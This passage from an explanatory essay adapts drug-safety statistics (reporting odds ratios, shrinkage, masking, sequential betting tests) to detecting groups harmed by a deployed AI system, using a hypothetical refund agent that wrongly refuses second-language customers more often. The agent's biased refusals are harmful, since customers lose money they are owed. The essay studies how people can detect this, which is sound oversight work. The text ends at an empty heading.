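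The group's reluctance to report cancels out only if it applies equally to all harms. Second-language writers may be especially unlikely to report a refusal, for example because they don't know that the company owed them money. If they reported refusals 0.4 times as often as other customers, and everything else 0.6 times as often, they would send about 16 reports about refusals. The odds ratio would then be 1.0 and would not reveal the harm. Disproportionality can detect a change in the pattern of a group's harms, but not a uniform increase. If the update made every kind of problem 50% more common in the group, a and b would rise together and the ratio would stay near 1.

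Twenty-four reports are also too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated as in *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*, a 2026 study of a liver drug, is

exp [ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which gives 0.96 to 2.25. This includes 1, so the company can't rule out chance. Almost 90% of the sum under the square root comes from 1/24, and more reports from other customers would therefore hardly help. The company would need about two and a half months of reports in the same proportions for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 1. The A/B test needed about five days, but staff had to know which refusals were wrongful.

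Even a precise ratio does not measure risk. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused a harm or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs. In the refund example, the odds ratio comes close to the true relative risk only because the example assumes that reluctance to report is the same for all problems. A real company would not know whether this assumption was true.

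### Looking inside one group

Regulators have used these measures to find harms in particular groups. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, give the example of hepatitis in patients given the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The World Health Organization's global database contained 297 reports of the two together, fewer than the 350 expected, so there was no sign of a problem overall. But among patients aged 75 to 86 there were 58 reports where 34 were expected, and among those over 85, 31 where 13 were expected. The drug's product information now lists hepatitis.

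The FDA first detected a vaccine safety signal through statistical screening alone when it received more reports than expected of seizures with fever in young children after the 2010–11 version of the flu vaccine Fluzone. In another analysis, the FDA found a stronger signal for severe liver injury with the thyroid drug propylthiouracil in patients aged 17 or under than in older patients. These analyses required only the patient's age, which many reports include. The refund company could compare language groups in the same way only if its complaint form or customer records included each customer's language.

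The ceftriaxone analysis compared elderly patients who took the drug with elderly patients who took other drugs. The closest equivalent for the refund company is to compare second-language writers' reports before and after the update. If they sent 16 reports about refusals and 290 about other things in the month before, the odds ratio is 1.5, with an interval of 0.78 to 2.88. This comparison removes the effect of any permanent difference between what second-language writers and other customers complain about. With only one month of earlier reports, it is less precise than the comparison with other customers, but a year of them would make it nearly as precise.

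### Taming small counts

Ratios based on a few reports can be absurdly high. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, which introduced a widely used solution, analysed a table of 1,398 drugs and 952 side effects. Its 1.3 million cells contained 4.9 million counts, fewer than four per cell on average. In a table like this, only 0.0001 reports of a rare combination may be expected by chance. A single report then gives a ratio of 10,000, although it may be a coincidence or a typing error.

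Bayesian shrinkage pulls such ratios back towards their usual size. It first estimates from all the cells how large the ratios usually are, and uses this as a starting guess for each cell. It then combines the guess with the cell's own reports. The guess dominates when a cell has only one or two reports, but has little influence when there are hundreds. The result is a range of plausible values for the cell's true ratio. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is the average of these values, calculated on a logarithmic scale. It is called "empirical" because the starting guess comes from the data rather than from an expert's opinion.

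In the FDA's drug data, a ratio of 10,000 based on one report shrinks to nearly 1, while a ratio of 10 based on 20 reports can be enough to stand out. The IC formula uses a simpler form of shrinkage, adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. This changes 1 / 0.0001 to 1.5 / 0.5001, or about 3, and puts the lower limit of the IC far below zero. The refund ratio, based on 24 reports, falls only from 1.42 to 1.40.

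Cutroneo and colleagues list the thresholds that analysts usually apply:

| Measure | Refund example | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 1.43 | at least 2, with at least 3 reports and a significance test |
| ROR | 1.47 (0.96 to 2.25) | lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| IC | 0.49 (lower limit −0.19) | lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | 1.42 before shrinkage | lower limit of at least 2 |

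The update falls short of all four thresholds. With enough reports, the lower limits of the ROR and the IC would pass theirs, but a 50% increase would never reach the threshold of 2 for the PRR and EBGM. A company that copied either of those thresholds from drug safety would, perhaps without realising it, ignore any harm that less than doubles.

Shrinkage also can't reveal a pattern that appears in only a few reports. If second-language writers made up 0.1% of customers instead of 5%, they would send about one report about a refusal every two months. A company that checks 50 groups for 20 kinds of problem has 1,000 tables, and about 25 of them would have an odds ratio with a lower limit above 1 by chance. Fusaroli and colleagues point out that shrinkage reduces the number of these false alarms but does not control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

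### When one problem hides another

A heavily reported problem can hide others, which is known as masking. For example, statins, which lower cholesterol, cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and now account for 43% of all reports of it in the global database. These reports make the expected number of rhabdomyolysis reports too high for every other drug, including the antidepressant venlafaxine. In 2003, venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis when 23 were expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports on statins, it had 14 when 6 were expected, which was already a signal. In the full database, the signal did not appear until 2010.

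Masking could easily happen in the refund example. Suppose the language menu on the company's website breaks and 300 second-language writers report it. The group's reports about problems other than refusals rise from 290 to 590, and its odds ratio for refusals falls from 1.47 to 0.72, so the group now seems to have unusually little trouble with refusals. Removing the menu reports restores the original ratio, but someone has to think of removing them.

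Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for osteonecrosis (death of bone tissue) outside the jaw, using 20.7 million FDA reports, in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*. As a check, they included 34 drugs with no plausible link to the condition, such as antihistamines, whose odds ratios should have been around 1. All 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. Removing the drugs that dominated the reports raised the estimates for the remaining drugs about 2.35-fold, which still left the typical unrelated drug well below 1.

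Masking on this scale may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier work that found important masking to be uncommon in large databases and to affect mainly rarely reported events. A single company is probably more vulnerable to masking, because it may have only a few dozen categories of complaint, and one bug can produce a large number of reports in any of them within a day.

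Publicity and lawsuits can distort the ratios in the opposite direction. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, the subject of mass litigation in the US, had an odds ratio of 158 for osteonecrosis, but lawyers had sent 84.5% of the reports. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.3. Reports of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine jumped in 1999, following a fraudulent and now retracted paper that claimed a link. A viral post in one language urging people to complain about an AI agent's refusals could likewise produce a strong signal for that language group, even if the agent had not changed.

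### What the FDA's reports on AI devices contain

The largest official collections of reports about AI concern medical devices, and they are limited. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found publicly searchable device safety databases in only three countries, the US, the UK and Australia. The UK database contains manufacturers' safety notices instead of reports from users. None of the three countries had a reporting process specific to AI. The Australian database couldn't be searched for AI at all, so the researchers planned to search it for "software" and sort the results by hand.

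*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in the FDA's device database to a set of 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. For comparison, the FDA received about 670,000 reports on all medical devices in 2013 alone. Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, mostly of misidentifications, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275, mainly of wrong readings.

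Babic and colleagues stress that this does not mean the two products are unsafe. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't show how often people used them. But with so many reports about two products, disproportionality is nearly useless for the other devices, since a third AI device would be compared mainly with reports of misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings. Most of the other devices also have few reports or none.

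Many of the reports also lack basic information, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The categories assigned to reports are also unreliable. Manufacturers had filed two reports as deaths, although nothing in the text of either suggested that the device was responsible. Some malfunction reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip.

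More reports of the same kind would not solve the main problem in detecting harmed groups, which is that individual users may be unable to tell that a system is wrong. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is clearly wrong, but a healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease, so no individual patient would have a malfunction to report. Such an error would be even harder to detect from reports if it affected only patients of one ethnic group.

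Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. The study searched for each device in the FDA's reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

| | Devices | Recalled |
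|---|---|---|
| At least one matching report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No matching report or notice | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report or notice were thus about ten times as likely to have been recalled, so the reports contain information about safety. But they would have given no warning of half the recalls. The true share without warning may be higher, because Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a report or notice existed by August 2024, and some may have appeared after the recall. It may also be lower, because they matched devices by name and may have missed some reports.

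The reports that came before a recall were not necessarily informative. Eighteen devices had at least one report or notice coded as containing too little information, and nine of these were recalled. Thirty-one devices had usage problems, meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer intended, and 12 of these were recalled. The codes describe what went wrong but not which patients were affected, so the study can't show whether any of the 43 recalls involved harm to a particular group.

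### Feedback from doctors who use AI scribes

A hospital or company that collects its own feedback can avoid some of these problems because it knows who used the product. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments on an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors at a large US hospital system used it in 50,123 appointments. They could comment on each note in the app, and did so in 467 appointments (0.93%).

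Dai and colleagues used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that did not concern safety. Seventy-two of the remaining 390 concerned medication, for example a wrong drug name or dose. Others described invented diagnoses, or statements by a relative that the scribe had attributed to the patient. The number of errors is unknown, since a doctor can correct a note without reporting the error, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented.

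One doctor sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total. The second-largest topic, with 67 comments, was missing details in sleep medicine notes, and these comments seem to have come from a single sleep specialist. A disproportionality analysis by specialty would probably have flagged sleep medicine, although the scribe may have been no worse there than elsewhere. Dai and colleagues tried limiting each doctor to ten comments, but the sleep topic remained.

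The formulas for the ratios assume that reports are independent, which is not true when one person sends several. In the refund example, if one customer had sent ten of the 24 reports about refusals, counting that customer once would reduce the odds ratio from 1.47 to 0.92. A company should count people instead of reports, which is easy when customers have accounts.

In the study, a routine cleaning step also hid a possible harm to a small group, patients who speak another language. A language model that summarised all 467 comments listed ten themes, one of which was poor notes from appointments with an interpreter, especially in languages other than English. The researchers' own grouping had placed a few comments about interpreters in a cluster that was mostly praise, and they removed this cluster as unrelated to safety. The theme does not appear in the model's summary of the remaining comments.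 A company that filters its complaints before analysing them could check what it has discarded, at least for the groups it is most concerned about.

### News catalogues and consumer complaints

Outside medicine, the best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which had recorded nearly 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Its entries can suggest hypotheses, much as case reports do. One recent entry describes an AI scribe that added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record, the same kind of error the American doctors described.

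Its counts can't support disproportionality ratios, however. The entries come mainly from news stories, so they reflect what journalists found interesting and what editors had time to add. Of the five incidents on its front page in mid-September 2026, two were about police officers who had used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track women they knew. One of these was based on a news story from October 2022. An analyst who compared products by date of entry would find a sudden excess of incidents for that brand, caused by when the entries were added. Wrongful refusals of $40 refunds will hardly ever make the news, even if they happen to 1,500 people a month.

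The complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is better suited to the purpose. It holds millions of complaints about banks, lenders and other financial firms, and each published record names the company, the product and the type of problem. Some records also have a tag for older consumers or members of the armed forces. An analyst could test whether refused refunds make up a larger share of older customers' complaints about a bank than of other customers' complaints. Complaints about credit reports have dominated the database in recent years, so the analyst would have to remove them first to avoid masking. The published records have no field for the consumer's language or for whether an AI agent made the decision.

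The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which is expected to reply to the consumer. It also publishes the type of response and uses complaints to decide what to investigate, but the process does not require anyone to calculate these ratios. A bank could reply on time to every older customer who complains about a refused refund without anyone noticing that older customers make this complaint unusually often.

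## Testing reports as they arrive to find the over-represented group

The refund company could not rule out chance from one month of reports, and more customers lose money while it waits for further reports. It could instead test reports as they arrive and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how to do this for any system that makes decisions about people or treats them, in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They tried their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, but not on an AI agent. Some of the same researchers wrote a follow-up, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, updated June 2026), in which they knew of no public reporting system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

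The test compares a group's share of the harm reports with its share of the users. A group is over-represented if

share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a number that the analyst chooses. With β = 1.2, a group that makes up 5% of users sets off the alarm only when there is strong evidence that it sends more than 6% of reports. Groups can overlap, so a report from a 70-year-old woman counts towards women, people over 65 and women over 65. They can also be non-demographic, such as everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine.

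Because the test uses the number of users, it can detect a rise in every kind of problem at once, which the reporting odds ratio misses. But unlike that ratio, it doesn't cancel out a group's general reluctance to report, and it requires knowing how many users belong to each group. A company can usually estimate this from its accounts. An outside organisation collecting reports would have little information beyond the reports themselves, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out.

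### What an excess of reports says about risk

A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues separate the two by defining the number of reports per harmed person, which they call the report-to-incidence ratio. A group's reporting rate is its harm rate multiplied by this ratio. Dividing by the same quantities for all users gives

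share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

By Bayes' rule, the left side equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate, and relative readiness is the group's reports per harmed person divided by the average.

Now suppose that the left side is at least β, and that the group's relative readiness is at most b. Then

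relative risk ≥ β / b

If every group reports at most 25% more readily than average, b is 1.25. A group that the test flags at β = 1.75 must then have a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The analyst can't calculate b from the reports alone, so has to assume a value or estimate it from other data. False reports also count towards b, because they add to the number of reports but not to the number of harmed people. If a campaign persuades one group to complain, that group's b may be far above 1.25, in which case the conclusion fails.

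Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm rate itself:

harm rate in the group ≥ (β − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the reporting rate of harmed members of the group and f is the reporting rate of unharmed members, both divided by the average reporting rate of all users. The formula requires h to be larger than f. With β = 1.5, f = 1 and h = 2, at least half the group has suffered the harm. For a rare harm, h is usually much larger, which makes this minimum share much smaller. In the refund case, harmed customers are roughly 100 times as likely to report a refusal as the average customer. The formula is more useful for choosing β than for estimating how many members were harmed. If β is at least as large as f, false reports alone can't explain why the group exceeded β.

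### The problem of repeated looks

Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly quickly raises its false alarm rate. At the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that the chance approaches 100% if an analyst keeps collecting data until the result looks significant.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested this on 1,000 simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect. The researchers checked each survey after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests raised false alarms far more than 5% of the time, while the sequential version did so less than 5% of the time.

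A sequential test achieves this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than an ordinary test does. Dai and colleagues check every group after every report and divide the permitted false alarm rate, α, by the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction). With α = 0.1, the test has at most a 10% chance of ever flagging any group that does not exceed the limit. They give two ways to run the test.

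### Counting reports: the sequential Z-test

The sequential Z-test counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. After t reports in total, the threshold is

t × β × share of users + C × √(2.07 × t × ln[number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² / α])

The first part is the number of reports expected from a group exactly at the limit, and the second is a margin for chance variation. In an ordinary test, this margin grows with the square root of t. Here the log₂ t term makes it grow slightly faster, which is enough to account for every check of the data as reports arrive.

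C reflects how much the count varies by chance. Setting C to 1/2 assumes the greatest possible variation, which occurs when a group is expected to send half of all reports. The guarantee then holds for any number of reports, but the margin is much too wide for a small group. An approximate version of the test sets C to √[p(1 − p)], where p is β times the group's share of users. Its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so the researchers allowed no alarms until a minimum number had arrived.

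Suppose the refund company tests 50 groups with β = 1.2 and α = 0.1, and has received 540 reports about refusals. If second-language writers did not exceed the limit, the expected number of reports from them would be at most 32. The alarm would require 88 reports from them if C = 1/2, or 59 in the approximate version.

### Betting against "no excess"

In the second method, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 for each group and bets that the group exceeds the limit. Before each report, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. A report from the group multiplies the wealth for that group by 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is defined as above, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − λp.

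For second-language writers, p is 0.06. With a stake of 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.47, and any other report multiplies it by 0.97. The game is fair if exactly 6% of reports come from the group, because the average factor is then 0.06 × 1.47 + 0.94 × 0.97 = 1. The gambler loses on average if the share is below 6%, but if it is above 6%, a well-chosen stake makes the wealth grow exponentially. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) explains this growth for the whole family of tests.

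The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α, which is 500 for 50 groups and α = 0.1. To see why this limits false alarms, suppose many gamblers each start with 1, play a fair or losing game, and stop if they reach 500. Their average wealth can't rise above 1. If more than one in 500 of them reached 500, those winners alone would push the average above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/500 for each group and at most 50/500, or 10%, across all 50.

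Statisticians call this limit Ville's inequality and the gambler's wealth an e-value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) presents the inequality as a theorem about a gambler who keeps betting to try to win a casino's entire capital and has little chance of succeeding.

The gambler does not need to know the size of the excess in advance. The stake starts at 0, and an algorithm called Online Newton Step raises it after each report from the group and lowers it after each report from anyone else. The steps shrink as reports accumulate. The final wealth is then never far below what the best fixed stake would have earned.

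The threshold is somewhat stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an example of a test set to a 5% false alarm rate whose actual rate is 3.2%. Analysts who commit in advance to an end date for monitoring can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect harm sooner. This could suit a company that knows when it will replace its agent.

### Young men and myocarditis

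To find out how quickly the tests could have detected a real harm, Dai and colleagues used reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA run. Covid-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers ran the tests on reports that mentioned myocarditis after a Covid-19 vaccine, in the order they had arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and set α to 0.1. They chose a β of at least 2, assuming that no group's false reporting rate would exceed twice the average reporting rate.

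Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first and boys aged 12 to 17 later. The table gives the date of each alarm in 2021 and the total number of reports received by then.

| Test | β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-test, approximate | 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| | 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 302 (15 May) |
| | 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 324 (18 May) |
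| Z-test, C = 1/2 | 2.0 | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| | 2.5 | 74 (31 March) | 546 (1 June) |
| | 3.0 | 111 (20 April) | 612 (6 June) |
| Betting test | 2.0 | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| | 2.5 | 69 (28 March) | 259 (11 May) |
| | 3.0 | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) |

Boys came later partly because 12- to 15-year-olds could not get the vaccine until about 10 May. The researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times and ran the tests with β = 2. Within the first 100 reports, the approximate Z-test flagged a group in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 and the stricter Z-test in about 20. The real order was thus fairly favourable to the two slower tests, perhaps because few teenagers were reporting yet.

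These dates are early, but the researchers already knew which harm to look for. They suggest that case reports in early 2021 could have prompted someone to examine myocarditis. For the alarm to come in February, someone would have had to choose myocarditis within about ten weeks of the start of the vaccination campaign. Testing 1,000 side effects in all 29 groups, instead of choosing one side effect, would raise the betting threshold from 290 to 290,000, but because wealth grows exponentially, the alarm would need only a little over twice as many reports.

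A bigger problem with testing everything is that many illnesses are more common in one group anyway. Older men would send a large share of the heart attack reports even if the vaccine caused no heart attacks. Myocarditis is also more common in young men even without vaccination, so their over-representation alone doesn't show that the vaccine caused it. Better evidence came from the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which follows both vaccinated and unvaccinated people through their medical records. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the Datalink showed higher rates of myocarditis within seven days of vaccination at ages 12 to 39, peaking at about 38 cases per million second doses.

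The group sizes were also partly guesses. The government's vaccination figures gave separate totals by age and by sex, so the researchers multiplied the two shares, which assumes that the proportion of men was the same at every age. Any resulting error probably matters little here, because the excess was so large. In data from *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations*, people aged 12 to 29 received about 60 million of nearly 318 million doses, or 19%, but people under 29 accounted for 60% of the reports of myocarditis or of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A 10% error in a group's size could not create an excess that large, but it could easily distort a test with β = 1.2.

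### Refused mortgages

The mortgage experiment is closer to the use of AI agents because it concerns decisions that may treat groups unfairly. In 2021 the journalists Martinez and Kirchner found large racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues selected 183,000 applicants refused by three of the largest lenders from the same public data, and divided them by race, sex and age into 115 groups. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning that their debts were low compared with their income.

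No reporting system existed for these refusals, so the researchers simulated three:

| | Healthy ratio | Manageable | Unmanageable | Struggling | Highest relative readiness to report (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier applicants report more | 90% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Every refused applicant reports | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Healthier applicants report less | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2.7 |

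They wanted to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2, so they started at β = 1.2, which is enough if all groups report equally readily (b = 1), and then tried higher values. They ran each combination on 100 random orderings of the reports, again with α = 0.1. The average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm was as follows, with the flagged group's average true relative risk in brackets.

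| β | Healthier applicants report more | Every refused applicant reports | Healthier applicants report less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups did suffer the harm more often, by at least 65% on average. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower, and the groups it flagged were only slightly worse off than those flagged at 1.2. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later. They show that this change does not invalidate the results.

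The approximate Z-test was much faster, needing between 60 and 4,959 reports on average, but it was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and healthier applicants reporting less, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The Z-test with C = 1/2 needed between 1,065 and 29,751 reports, and in the hardest setting none of its 100 runs raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. The betting test seems the best of the three for most purposes.

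The bound β / b is much weaker than the test's actual results. With β = 1.2 and b = 2.7, it guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.44, so the group could suffer less harm than average. The good results therefore depend on the pattern of refusals in these data, and the test might do worse on another lender's data.

The simulations also assume that people report far more often than they usually do. Doctors using the AI scribe commented on fewer than 1% of appointments. If 1% of the 183,000 refused applicants sent a report, 638 reports would take about four months to arrive and 16,425 would take nine years. Reporting in the simulations also depended only on debt, so no group stayed silent for other reasons, such as distrust or not knowing it could complain.

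The experiment also may not have measured discrimination. The harm rate is the number of healthy applicants refused, divided by all members of the group, so a group with a larger share of healthy applicants would have a higher rate even if the lenders treated everyone alike. A company monitoring a refund agent has a similar problem if one group asks for more refunds than another. It should use each group's share of refund requests instead of its share of customers.

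### The refund agent

In the refund example, second-language writers are 5% of customers and sent 24 of the 540 reports about refusals, or 4.4%. The test raises no alarm, although the agent wrongly refuses them 50% more often than everyone else. Their risk relative to the average customer is 1.5 / 1.025 = 1.46, but they send only 0.61 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as the average customer. Multiplying the two gives 0.89, which is below any sensible β. Collecting reports for more months would only confirm that the group is under-represented among them.

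The test would be slow even if second-language writers reported refusals as readily as everyone else. They would then send about 41 of 557 reports a month, or 7.3%. With 50 groups, β = 1.2, α = 0.1 and the best possible fixed stake, the betting test would need about 4,300 reports, which would take nearly eight months to arrive. For a group that makes up 0.1% of customers and has the same 50% increase, the test would take more than 25 years. Dai and colleagues prove that when two groups have the same relative excess, their tests find the larger one first.

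If the company knew that the group's relative readiness was 0.61, it could set β to 1.2 × 0.61 = 0.73. The formula β / b also works when β is below 1. A share of 4.4% would then count as an excess because it is above 3.6%. At this rate the betting test would need more than a year of reports. The company would also have to measure how readily the group reports, for example by having staff find wrongful refusals in a random sample and check how many of those customers had complained.

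The company could instead replace the group's share of customers with its share of complaints about everything else, which is 3.1%. This combines the betting test with the idea behind the odds ratio, and would need roughly four months of reports with β = 1. This version again assumes that the group is equally reluctant to report every kind of problem, and the published bound on relative risk does not apply to it.

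Both tests would still be running after the version of the agent they were meant to check had been replaced. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, apply similar tests to social media posts and let analysts reset them when a developer releases a new model. A refund company that updated its agent every week would collect only about 125 reports about refusals between resets. The company could instead let the test run across versions, but an alarm would then not show which update had caused the harm, and months of reports from before a harmful update would delay the alarm.

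## Who reports harm and who stays silent

In the refund example, we have assumed so far that second-language writers report problems 60% as often as other customers. Small differences can produce a gap that large. To report a harm, a person has to notice it, blame the agent for it, and know where to send the report. If second-language writers are 15% less likely than others to get past each of these three steps, they send 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61 times as many reports per wrongful refusal. Publicity, organised campaigns and software that files complaints for customers increase the number of reports. Researchers have measured several of these effects, mainly in medicine and city government.

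### How much goes unreported

According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Hazell and others compared reports with the results of closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices and found that around 94% of side effects went unreported. Even very severe reactions often go unreported. Of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, however, staff reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

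Underreporting would mostly cause delay if it were equal across groups. If 94% of wrongful refusals went unreported in every group, comparisons between groups would still be correct, but the company would need about 17 times as long to collect the same number of reports as it would with full reporting. Comparisons become misleading when the rate of underreporting differs between groups.

Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report. The most common reason was ignorance, meaning that patients did not recognise a side effect or did not know that they could report it or how (11% to 73% of patients, depending on the study). Others assumed that any drug on the market must be safe (15% to 36%) or found reporting too much work (4% to 17%). In the three studies that found a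 link with education, more educated patients were more likely to report. The findings on age conflicted.

If any of these reasons were more common among second-language writers, it would weaken the signal for that group. They may be less likely to know the refund policy, for example, or to find a complaint form that exists only in English. A harm that nobody notices produces no reports, as with the Project Deal participants who thought their worse deals were fair.

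### Not knowing that the product has changed

February 2011 brought a change in the composition of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine sold in Israel since 1981. Health professionals began hearing from patients with symptoms of an overactive or underactive thyroid but, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, did not link the symptoms to the new tablets because they did not know about the change. Similar changes had already led to hundreds of reports in Denmark and New Zealand, but the company passed on incomplete information, which kept the Israeli health ministry from acting in advance.

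A customer who gets a wrong refusal after an unannounced update to an agent may likewise blame something other than the update. Second-language writers could easily assume that they worded the request badly. This would also reduce reports from the group that the update harms.

### Surges after publicity

Publicity can increase reporting. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) studied a switch of 45,000 New Zealanders to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The national centre received an average of 6 reports a month about the new version before any news coverage, about 26 after newspaper articles, and 79 during four months of television coverage.

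Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the broadcasts did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7. Suicidal thoughts went from about 6% to 10% of all reported side effects, while dizziness stayed at 3%. Disproportionality would therefore have increased for suicidal thoughts, although the earlier percentages are based on only two reports of suicidal thoughts and one of dizziness. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug.

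Official warnings seem to affect reporting less than television does. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared how many reports the FDA received in the six months before and after warnings about 43 drugs. As a control, they made the same comparison around a sham date 15 months before each warning. Reports rose after 21 of the warnings and 25 of the sham dates, and rose by at least half after seven of each.

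Four of the five researchers worked for a company that analysed such reports. The sham dates also fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use was probably growing faster, which could have hidden a real effect. Hoffman and colleagues list earlier studies that did find surges, mostly for single drugs or small groups of drugs. In France, for instance, reports of the muscle disorder rhabdomyolysis more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. An analyst should check for a surge after each warning instead of assuming one.

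Publicity strengthens the signal for the group it reaches and weakens it for other groups. If a news story about the refund agent appeared in the majority language, most of the new reports would come from customers writing in their first language, so second-language writers would make up a smaller share of all reports.

### Campaigns and complaints written by agents

False or coordinated reports strengthen the signal for the group the senders belong to or claim to belong to, and reduce every other group's share of reports. Dai and colleagues cite review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews, as a warning to anyone who collects reports about AI.

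Personal agents can complain on their users' behalf, which adds a newer problem. In the refund example, customers report 24 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals among second-language writers and 516 of the 19,000 among everyone else. Suppose 5% of the other customers, but no second-language writers, have an agent that recognises and reports every wrongful refusal. Reports from other customers then rise to about 1,440, and second-language writers' share of all reports falls from 4.4% to 1.6%.

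If 5% of second-language writers also have such an agent, their share of complaints rises to 6.4%, close to their true 7.3% share of wrongful refusals. Automatic complaints could therefore reduce reporting bias, but only if every group used them equally. Automatic complaints could also hide who was harmed, because agents usually write fluently. A company that guessed customers' first language from their complaints would count these second-language writers with everyone else.

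### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

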